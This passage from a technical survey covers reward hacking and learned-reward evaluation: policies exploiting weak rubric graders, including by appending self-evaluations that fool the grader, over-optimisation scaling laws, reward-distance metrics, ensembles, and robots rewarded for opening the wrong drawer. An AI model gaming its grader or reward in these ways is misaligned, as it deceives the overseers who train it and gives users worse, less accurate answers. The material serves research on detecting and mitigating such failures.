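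Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the policy had just started to earn credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three stronger models rejected.

| Grader used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

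These figures cover only newly credited criteria, so they do not mean that most of the total reward was false. Both graders made similar kinds of errors. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as giving a dose but not the daily maximum. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted something related but not specific enough.

A cruder form of this appeared in the AdvancedIF project, run by He and colleagues. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the project's models learned to add long evaluations of their own answers, which fooled the grader. A claim that an answer meets every requirement is useless to the reader, but it can mislead a grader that has to check a dozen criteria. In response, He and colleagues added criteria that penalise such text, but this works only for tricks that somebody has noticed.

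Running three strong graders throughout training takes a lot of compute. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that takes less. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities get closer as the policy learns to meet the criteria without being shown them. Within each training run, this measure correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the strong graders' scores. In training with the weak grader, the measure stopped improving partway through, while the training reward kept rising.

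### When the rubric is incomplete

A better grader did not solve the whole problem. After a policy was trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the three stronger models preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

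The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Experts who can list the facts a good answer should contain still can't list every false or irrelevant statement a model might add. During training, the answers became longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones.

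This evidence is limited because the judgements made without a rubric also came from language models, though all three agreed on the direction of the changes. The researchers also did not test whether rubrics that gave more weight to faults would have prevented the decline.

### Hiding part of the rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by using only some of the criteria at each training step. For each prompt, the system drops a random share of the criteria, keeps at least three, and scores all the sampled answers on the ones that remain.

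Suppose one answer beats the average by meeting a single criterion of weight 4, and another beats it by meeting four criteria of weight 1 each. Both have an advantage of 4 under the full rubric. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, the expected advantage of both answers falls to 2, but its standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. The reward is therefore less reliable for a trick that satisfies one heavily weighted criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

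They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and tested them on other question sets with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the grader. The table gives the average score from Claude late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Model and questions | Full rubric | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
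| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropping criteria helped in nearly every case, with almost no drawback, but it only slowed the exploitation. With the full rubric, the 8B model's score on science questions fell 21.5 points from its peak, and with half the criteria dropped it still fell 16.4 points. On medical questions, dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none. Each setting had only one training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

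The best scores reached during training were similar with and without dropout. Training without dropout and stopping at the right moment would therefore have worked about as well, but finding that moment requires regular checks by a stronger grader such as Claude, which cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

A trick can also keep working if several criteria reward the same thing. If three criteria all reward clear organisation, dropping each independently with a probability of 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time, while dropping them as a group removes all three 50% of the time. Group dropping scored higher for every model size on both sets of questions.

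Both versions only select from the rubric's existing criteria, so neither can penalise false statements if no criterion does. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges working without a rubric preferred the original model. Claude also graded against rubrics in these tests, so they do not show whether dropout would reverse that preference.

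## Does the evidence determine the reward, and how can a learned reward be checked?

A learned reward may fit the evidence no better than other rewards do. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which rewards would still fit if the evidence were unlimited (*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, 2022). Their results describe the best case, because they assumed that people behave exactly as the learning method models them, which real demonstrators don't.

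### What unlimited evidence leaves open

In the table, "noisy" means that people follow the choice model with a known $\beta$, and "shaping" means adding a potential-based term.

| Unlimited evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Perfect demonstrations | Any reward under which the same actions are best |
| Noisy demonstrations | Shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible results |
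| The exact return of every complete trajectory | Shaping that adds nothing at the start |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping that adds the same amount at every start |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Only the reward for impossible moves |
| Error-free comparisons of clips of any length | At least the scale of the reward, and sometimes much more |

Perfect demonstrations also reveal very little about places that a good demonstrator never visits.

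People's choices reveal more about their rewards when they occasionally make mistakes, because in the choice model, mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10 to one person and 0, 9 and 10 to another. If neither ever makes a mistake, they rank the outcomes identically. If both follow the choice model with $\beta = 1$, the first person picks the middle outcome over the worst 73% of the time, and the second does so almost always. This difference matters when a robot must choose between the middle outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. The gamble is worth 5 on average, so the first person would want the robot to take it, and the second would want the middle outcome. Noisy answers lose this advantage if people's mistakes follow some other pattern.

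Even noisy demonstrations can leave open which outcome the reward favors. For example, a robot can either push a peg, which inserts it half the time and jams it otherwise, or hand the peg to a person, which is worth 0.3. If an insertion is worth 1 and a jam 0, pushing is worth 0.5 on average. Swapping these two values leaves the average unchanged, so both rewards predict the same demonstrations, whether perfect or noisy.

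This ambiguity is harmless as long as nothing changes, because pushing is the best choice under both rewards. If a better gripper raises the success rate to 90%, pushing is worth 0.9 under the first reward and 0.1 under the second, so a robot with the second reward hands over every peg. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if an action's results have different probabilities in a new environment, a reward that fits all the old demonstrations can give that action any average value. This can't happen if the reward depends only on the current state and action, but then the reward can't distinguish an insertion from a jam.

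Comparing a clip of an insertion with a clip of a jam would settle the matter. Two kinds of evidence together narrow down the reward further than either alone if each rules out rewards that the other allows. However, most kinds leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, so watching the same person in several environments, for example with both grippers, may help more.

### Why watching a trained policy is a poor test

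The usual way to check a learned reward is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. Gleave and colleagues give an example in which this check can miss an error. A person prefers A to B and B to C, but a robot learns to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as A is available, the robot goes to A and the reward looks correct. If A becomes unavailable, the robot goes to C, the person's last choice, instead of B.

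This is a false positive, in which a bad reward passes the test. The test can also produce false negatives, in which the reward is right but training fails. A robot that starts from scratch with a sparse reward for inserting a peg may never insert it, and an observer could wrongly blame the reward. Training a policy also takes a lot of time and computation, and it tests the reward only in the environment where the policy runs.

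### Comparing two rewards directly

In 2020, Gleave and colleagues introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (*EPIC*), a three-step method for measuring the distance between two rewards without training a policy.

1. Remove any shaping from both rewards. Write $m(x)$ for the average reward of moves out of state $x$, with the action and the next state drawn at random, and $\bar m$ for the average of $m$ over randomly drawn states. The reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$ becomes

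$$R(s, a, s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar m$$

2. Calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the two results over a chosen set of moves, called the *coverage distribution*.
3. Convert the correlation to a distance, $D = \sqrt{(1 - \rho)/2}$. This is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

Suppose a robot can move from any of the three places to any other or stay where it is, and arriving at A, B or C is worth 3, 2 or 1 to the person. Let $\gamma = 1$, and add shaping with a potential of 6 at A and 0 elsewhere. Moving from B to A now earns 3 + 6 = 9. Moves out of A earn −2 on average, moves out of B earn 4, and all moves together average 2, so the formula gives 9 − 2 − 4 − 2 = 1. Without the shaping, the move earns 3 and all three averages are 2, so the formula also gives 3 + 2 − 2 − 2 = 1.

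After this step, arriving at A, B or C is worth 1, 0 or −1. If the learned reward gives 3 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, those values become 1, −1 and 0. The correlation over all nine moves is 0.5, and the EPIC distance is also 0.5. The distance is above zero because the learned reward puts B and C in the wrong order, an error that can't be seen by watching a robot that always goes to A.

The distance also limits how much return a robot can lose. If $\pi_A$ is the best policy for the true reward $R_A$ and $\pi_B$ is the best policy for the learned reward $R_B$, then

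$$G_{R_A}(\pi_A) - G_{R_A}(\pi_B) \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A \rVert_2}{1 - \gamma}\, D(R_A, R_B)$$

where $G_{R_A}$ is the expected return under the true reward and $\lVert R_A \rVert_2$ measures the reward's overall size. The number $K$ depends on coverage. If one of these policies is certain to make some move at some moment, and that move makes up 1% of the coverage distribution, $K$ is at least 100. If the distribution leaves the move out, the bound doesn't apply.

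The bound holds even in untested environments and guarantees that the loss shrinks to zero as the distance does, but it is too loose to be much use as an estimate of the loss. In the three-place example, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and equal coverage of all nine moves, the bound is more than 1,500 points, although the best and worst policies differ by only 20.

Gleave and colleagues tested how well EPIC predicts success in a simulated maze, where a point must go round a wall to reach a goal. They measured each reward's distance from the true one, using moves from a random policy or from a mixture of random and expert behaviour. They then trained new policies on each reward in the same maze and in one with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better.

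| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, mixture | Return, same maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from numerical labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

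The policies that AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) trained alongside its rewards did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. Anyone who judged the rewards only by watching those policies would have approved them, but new policies trained on the same rewards failed. Fu and colleagues designed the state-only version of AIRL to learn reusable rewards, and in their own experiments it did, so how well it works evidently depends on the task.

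The researchers designed Mirage to defeat the test. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the goal. Random moves rarely reach that spot, so the distance looked tiny. The mixture reached it more often, because expert moves took the point round the wall and random moves then took it away from the goal.

### Problems with EPIC, and two successors

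To remove shaping, EPIC has to evaluate the reward for moves between randomly paired states, and many of these moves are impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A neural network trained only on real movements is likely to give an arbitrary output for such a move.

Their alternative, *DARD* (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to choose next states that could follow, or nearly so. They compared DARD with EPIC on a simulated robot arm. A policy trained on a reward learned from numerical labels had a return of 82, while one trained on a reward learned from comparisons had a return of 33. With random moves, EPIC nevertheless put the reward learned from comparisons slightly closer to the true one (0.165 against 0.182). DARD ranked the two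 correctly, with distances of 0.050 for the reward learned from labels and 0.064 for the one learned from comparisons, but this gap is small given the large difference in performance. DARD is also sensitive to noise when neighbouring moves have nearly the same reward, as they do when a robot moves in tiny steps and its reward is minus the distance to the goal.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) criticises both EPIC and DARD. EPIC can give a positive distance between two rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment. Its bound on lost return also scales with the size of the reward, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies earn nearly the same return. The DARD paper gave no such bound.

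They proposed a family of distances called *STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison). One version starts by choosing any fixed policy $\pi$, such as random movement, and replaces each reward with

$$c(R)(s, a, s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s, a, S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\right]$$

where $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under $\pi$, and $S'$ is a state that can follow from action $a$. This removes shaping and also averages over an action's possible results. The method then scales both rewards to the same size and measures the distance $d$ between them.

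Suppose someone replaces one policy with another that the learned reward ranks at least as high. Let $\ell$ be the largest true return they could lose by doing so, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. For any given environment there are positive constants $L$ and $U$ such that

$$L\, d \le \ell \le U\, d$$

A small STARC distance therefore guarantees a small loss, and a large one means some change of policy would cause a large loss. Any other distance with both guarantees differs from STARC by at most constant factors.

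These guarantees apply to one environment at a time. With the old gripper, the STARC distance between the reward for insertions and the reward for jams is correctly zero, because both rank every policy the same way. With the new gripper, the distance is not zero, but calculating it requires knowing about the new gripper. EPIC is designed so that it doesn't require knowledge of how the environment behaves, so it is better suited to a robot whose future environment is uncertain.

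On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, distance correlated with lost return at 0.78 for EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for STARC. STARC is harder to estimate in larger environments. In another simulated arm task, the estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped version of it, where the correct value is zero, and 1.71 for its exact opposite. The estimates still ranked four rewards in the expected order, so they can show which of several rewards is closest to the true one, but not whether any of them is close.

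All three measures compare the learned reward with the true reward, but people usually learn a reward because they don't have the true one. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods, since those that agree are more likely to be right. But methods can agree on the wrong reward if they share a flaw, such as relying on labellers who all judge depth from the same camera angle.

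### Looking inside a learned reward

Another way to check a learned reward is to find out what it responds to. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained neural networks to predict the true reward in simple games, then examined the networks with *saliency maps*, which show how strongly each part of an image affects the output.

In one game, an agent moves across a grid to a goal block and receives a reward of 1 when it covers the block. The learned reward network took two images as input, one from before each move and one from after it. A saliency map showed that its output depended mostly on the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal block was visible and 1 if it wasn't, since an agent standing on the block hides it. They tested this by editing images by hand. When they removed the block,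 the network output nearly 1. When they added a second block and put the agent on one of the two, the network output about 0.

This reward matches the true one in the original game, but it would also give an agent reward for destroying the goal. In a version with two goals, policies trained on the learned reward still did almost as well as policies trained on the true one. The learned reward was lower everywhere in that version, but still highest on a goal block.

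In the Atari game Seaquest, the network relied mainly on the score display, which changes as soon as the player earns a point. In Breakout, the display changes one step late, and the network followed the ball instead. When the researchers hid the score in Seaquest, the network's output became much noisier. A policy trained on that noisier output still earned 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward.

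Saliency maps can show what a reward depends on, but not whether that dependence will change behaviour. Doubling every reward is a large change that leaves the best policy the same, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may be a small change that alters it. Michaud and colleagues also warn that these methods can miss problems and give engineers a false sense of security.

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, dealt with some of the irrelevant differences by simplifying a reward before anyone looks at it. Their method searches for the potential $\Phi$ that makes the reward as close to zero as possible on average:

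$$\min_{\Phi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|R(s, a, s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\right|\,\right]$$

A second version makes the reward change as little as possible from one step to the next. Both versions add only potential-based terms, so the best policy stays the same. The researchers took a grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and hid this pattern by adding shaping, some of it random. The method recovered something close to the original reward.

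On the grid, rewards learned from simulated comparisons or demonstrations still looked noisy after simplification, and those learned from demonstrations differed more from the true reward. In a task where a car must climb a hill, rewards learned from comparisons became simpler but kept some noise. Simplifying shaped versions of the true reward in the same task left no such noise, so Jenner and Gleave concluded that the remaining noise was probably real error in the learned rewards. A plot of the reward doesn't show whether such errors affect the trained policy.

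Some researchers make a learned reward easier to check by learning it in a readable form, such as a decision tree. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) notes that this can make the reward less accurate, and instead uses alternative trajectories to explain an existing reward.

### Accuracy tests for language models

Researchers usually test a reward model for text on comparisons that were not in its training data, because its rewards can't be plotted on a grid. *RewardBench* (2024) pairs a better and a worse response to each prompt, with prompts that cover chat, reasoning and safety. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the better response higher.

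*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with new prompts written by people. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), it has 1,865 cases on factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instructions, safety and ties. Except in the ties cases, the reward model has to pick the best of four responses. Models score about 20 points lower than on the first version, but some of that drop may come from the format. Guessing gives 25% instead of 50%, and a model that ranks the best response above each wrong one 80% of the time would rank it above all three only 51% of the time if its errors were independent.

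Malik and colleagues report that scores on the new test correlate highly with performance in later use. They also acknowledge that better tests have not yet made reward models more useful, and that simpler methods that skip the reward model reportedly work better in many cases. In robotics, Lee and colleagues used RoboReward's benchmark and found a similar link between accuracy and policy success.

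### Why an accurate reward model can teach poorly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on the gaps between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured these gaps by the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores across responses $y$ that the current policy $\pi$ writes to a prompt:

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi}\left[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\right]$$

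Reinforcement learning makes responses more likely if they score above average. If all the likely responses score nearly the same, there is little basis for making any of them more likely.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to write a good, a fair or a poor answer, and their true values are 1, 0.5 and 0. One reward model scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, which is the right order. Another scores them 0.9, 0 and 0.5, which puts the poor answer above the fair one. In the simplest kind of policy, where training adjusts each answer's probability separately, the average true value at first rises 20 times as fast with the second model. This is because the second model scores the good answer far above the other two, which outweighs its mistake in ordering them.

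Engineers usually put reward models on a common scale, but a model may still use most of its range to distinguish sensible answers from gibberish that the policy never writes, and give all the sensible answers similar scores.

Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as $\text{Var}^{-1/3}$, where the variance is averaged over the training prompts. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. They also proved that for any starting policy, training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and faster with one whose accuracy is at most $2/n$ on $n$ possible responses. A model that ranks the best response first and all the others in reverse order has an accuracy of $2/n$. The second proof covers only the simplest kind of policy, and all the proofs assume exact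 calculation of quantities that real training can only estimate.

Experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory. In some cases, training on a reward model with higher variance produced better policies than training on the true reward itself. But a reward model that speeds up training can still produce a bad policy, and Razin and colleagues note that lower accuracy makes reward hacking more likely.

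The same reward model's scores can also vary widely across one policy's responses but only slightly across another's, so no single leaderboard can identify the best reward model for every policy. Benchmarks may contain responses unlike those the policy generates. A more relevant test would have people compare responses the policy itself generated for its training prompts, then check whether the reward model agrees with their judgments and how far apart its scores are.

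## What happens when a policy is trained hard against a learned reward?

A reward model can do well on a test set and still steer a policy toward bad outputs if the policy trains against it for long enough. The reward model is most accurate on outputs like those in its training data. Training pushes the policy toward outputs that score highly, and some of the highest scores are the reward model's largest errors.

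Suppose a chatbot writes a bizarre, worthless answer once in 1,000 tries, and the reward model scores that answer 5. Every other answer gets an accurate score between 0 and 3, so the reward model is right 99.9% of the time. If the system writes 10 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it keeps a bizarre one 1% of the time, and the selection improves quality a good deal. If it writes 1,000 answers, it keeps a bizarre one 63% of the time, and with 10,000 it nearly always does.

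Purely random errors would be less harmful. If true quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average 2 points better and 2 points overrated. Quality then rises half as fast as the score, but it never falls. Quality falls only when errors get worse as outputs move away from the training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy ends up writing answers far longer than anyone wants.

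Some rewards are wrong from the start. If labellers reliably prefer flattery, a reward model can predict their choices perfectly, and even light training against it will make the policy more sycophantic. More labels of the same kind won't fix this. In over-optimisation, by contrast, light training improves the policy and further training makes it worse.

### The 2022 curves

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen summaries improve and then get worse, but every point on their curve required human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made such curves easier to measure by replacing the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and used the gold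 model's score as the true quality.

They optimised in two ways. *Best-of-n* sampling writes $n$ responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. This leaves the policy unchanged, but the selected responses have a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ from its ordinary output. The other method was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in true quality closely followed

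$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

with $a$ and $b$ fitted separately for each method. Roughly, $a$ describes how much early optimisation helps and $b$ how quickly the reward model's errors catch up. The researchers chose the first formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, where its slope, $a - b - b\log d$, is zero. With the illustrative values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the peak is at $d = e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5.

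| $d$ | KL divergence | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12 | 144 | 0.07 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, while $a$ stayed about the same under reinforcement learning. In the example, lowering $b$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak to $d = 10.3$ and raises it from 1.79 to 3.09. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, while training on 8,000 different ones helped substantially. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

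The gold model is a convenient stand-in for people but can't replace them. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The response a small proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge". Its highest-scoring response out of 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado. The proxy scored that sentence far higher than "A sponge" (0.90 against 0.23), while the gold model scored it far lower (−0.34 against 0.48). But the gold model gave its highest score, 0.55, to a later choice about a pothole that lets water damage passing vehicles. The curves show how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not any errors in the gold model.

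### What later studies changed

Methods such as DPO, which skip the reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits them when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the logarithm in the formula.

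Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$, and people have compared $M$ pairs. Leaving out a factor for how many responses suit a given prompt, the gain from a policy with KL divergence $K$ is at most about

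$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min(K, \log M)}$$

The divergence $K$ limits the gain because a policy close to its starting point can't select very strongly among responses. The gain also depends on the data, since a policy has no basis for choosing among responses that nobody has compared. A team should therefore let $K$ grow in proportion to $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the useful divergence but raises the ceiling on quality by only 41%.

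Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. Peak quality grew roughly as the square root of $\log M$, and much more slowly than $M$ or its square root. The evidence against plain $\log M$ is weaker. With the smallest proxy and error-free labels, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation and $\log M$ explained 99.0%. The researchers increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the tests can't separate the benefit of more labels from that of more varied prompts. They selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy.

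### KL penalties and early stopping

Using a KL penalty assumes that the reward model is reliable near the starting policy and that the policy must move far from there to reach the model's errors. Gao and colleagues found that, in their experiments, the penalty affected true quality in the same way as stopping early. The policy stopped moving sooner, but at any given divergence it was no better than one trained without the penalty. They warned that this result could depend on their training settings.

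Stopping early works only if the team can tell when to stop. The proxy score doesn't help because it keeps rising, so people or a stronger grader must check quality throughout training, as in the rubric experiments. A KL limit found with one method may also be wrong for another, because reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement.

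Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty gives almost no protection if the reward errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large errors are rare but not exponentially rare. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

For example, suppose the starting policy has a probability of $1/t^2$ of producing an output that the reward model overrates by more than $t$ points. A new policy behaves the same way, except that 1% of its outputs are overrated by more than 1,000 points. Its average reward is at least 10 points higher, but its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.08. If instead one output in 100,000 is overrated by more than a million points, the average reward still rises by at least 10 points, with a divergence of about 0.00015. In both cases, the quality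 of nearly all outputs is unchanged. If the probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, raising the average reward by 10 points this way would require a divergence of about 10, however large the errors.

Kwa and colleagues proved that when the learned reward's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can get arbitrarily high reward while barely diverging from the original policy and without improving true quality. They also proved that weakening the penalty on divergence can raise true quality without limit if quality has no upper bound and quality and error are independent and light-tailed. True quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that real errors don't meet these conditions.

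The catastrophic case remains theoretical for language models. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the smaller one's scores looked light-tailed on random strings of tokens. The larger one's scores looked light-tailed on text from an ordinary chatbot, but the evidence from random strings was ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would score highly. If 1% of responses used the best text they found, the average reward would rise by about 0.02 points, at a KL divergence of 13. Putting an upper limit on the reward rules out the catastrophic case, but not ordinary over-optimisation.

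### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble relies on different reward models making different mistakes. Suppose five of them score a strange response 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all score a sensible one 1.5. The strange response has the higher average, 2 to 1.5, but the sensible one has the higher minimum, 1.5 to 1. Subtracting half the variance from each average also puts the sensible response ahead, 1.5 to 0.

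Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested all three rules with five reward models and a larger gold model. In some experiments, they made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 responses, taking the lowest score or penalising variance prevented any visible over-optimisation, but plain averaging did not when the labels were noisy.

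Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it, but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, the penalty needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the quality of the final policy.

Coste and colleagues trained the five models on the same data from the same pretrained model, varying only the random seed. If all five had scored the strange response 6, none of the rules would have helped. Shared errors also limit averaging. If $k$ models have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

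$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{k}\right)$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, five models reduce the variance by 40%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than half.

In language models, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles worked better when their members also came from different pretraining runs. Even then, the members shared some errors, which policies exploited. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) similarly argues that ensembles can't eliminate reward hacking without more information about responses unlike the training data. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) assumes shared failures and examines when averaging can help.

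### Fresh labels during training

A team can supply that information in rounds, by retraining the reward model on comparisons of the latest policy's outputs. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, and $a$ and $b$ stay the same, the total gain is

$$d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

In the earlier example, four rounds would raise the gain at $d = 4.5$ from 1.79 to about 4.3. Gao and colleagues cautioned that the formula must stop holding if the rounds become too short.

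Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a small language model, with labels from a gold model. Relabelling greatly reduced over-optimisation. In the first round, true quality fell below its starting level at a KL divergence of roughly 200, but by the fourth it stayed above that level even at high divergences. The improvement slowed after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained under every variant.

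The best variant trained each new reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarted the policy from its original version every round. In Gao and colleagues' calculation, each round instead continues from the last. When Wolf and colleagues tried continuing from the previous round's policy, it over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover, partly because its outputs had become less varied. A better reward model may therefore not fix a policy that has already over-optimised.

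When the reward models had 70 million parameters, combining those from different rounds improved little on using only the latest one. With 160 million parameters, using their average or lowest score came close to the best variant by the fourth round.

Fresh labels also help only if the labeller recognises the new failure. A gold model does so by definition, but people can miss it, as they did when judging a robot hand from a misleading camera angle.

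### Robots that open the wrong drawer

Robot policies, such as the one that triggered false positives in an insertion classifier, also exploit learned rewards. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a case that is harder to notice because the robot also gets better at its task. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers. They counted successes and *wrong-object failures*, in which the robot opened the upper drawer but not the middle one. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. The table shows the changes in percentage points after training.

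| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. In 120 trials per reward, policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time, compared with 10.0% for policies trained on the simulator's measure.

Robometer looked accurate on the usual test, scoring a success above a failure 85% of the time. But in most failures the robot achieved very little, which made them easy to recognise. Against wrong-object failures, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61, and all attempts 0.32. Light training with a KL penalty makes an outcome more common if its average score is above the overall average, the same condition that Shapira and colleagues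 derived for sycophancy. Successes and wrong-object failures therefore both became more common, replacing attempts that achieved little.

Early stopping does not solve this problem, because the reward model was already wrong about something the starting policy often did. Wrong-object failures increased with KL divergence at every checkpoint, so gentler training only slowed the increase. Stronger optimisation also produced the familiar fall in success. In a separate experiment, a selector learned to choose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise that determined the robot's movements. In two runs it settled on the highest-scoring sequences, wrong-object failures became dominant, and success fell.

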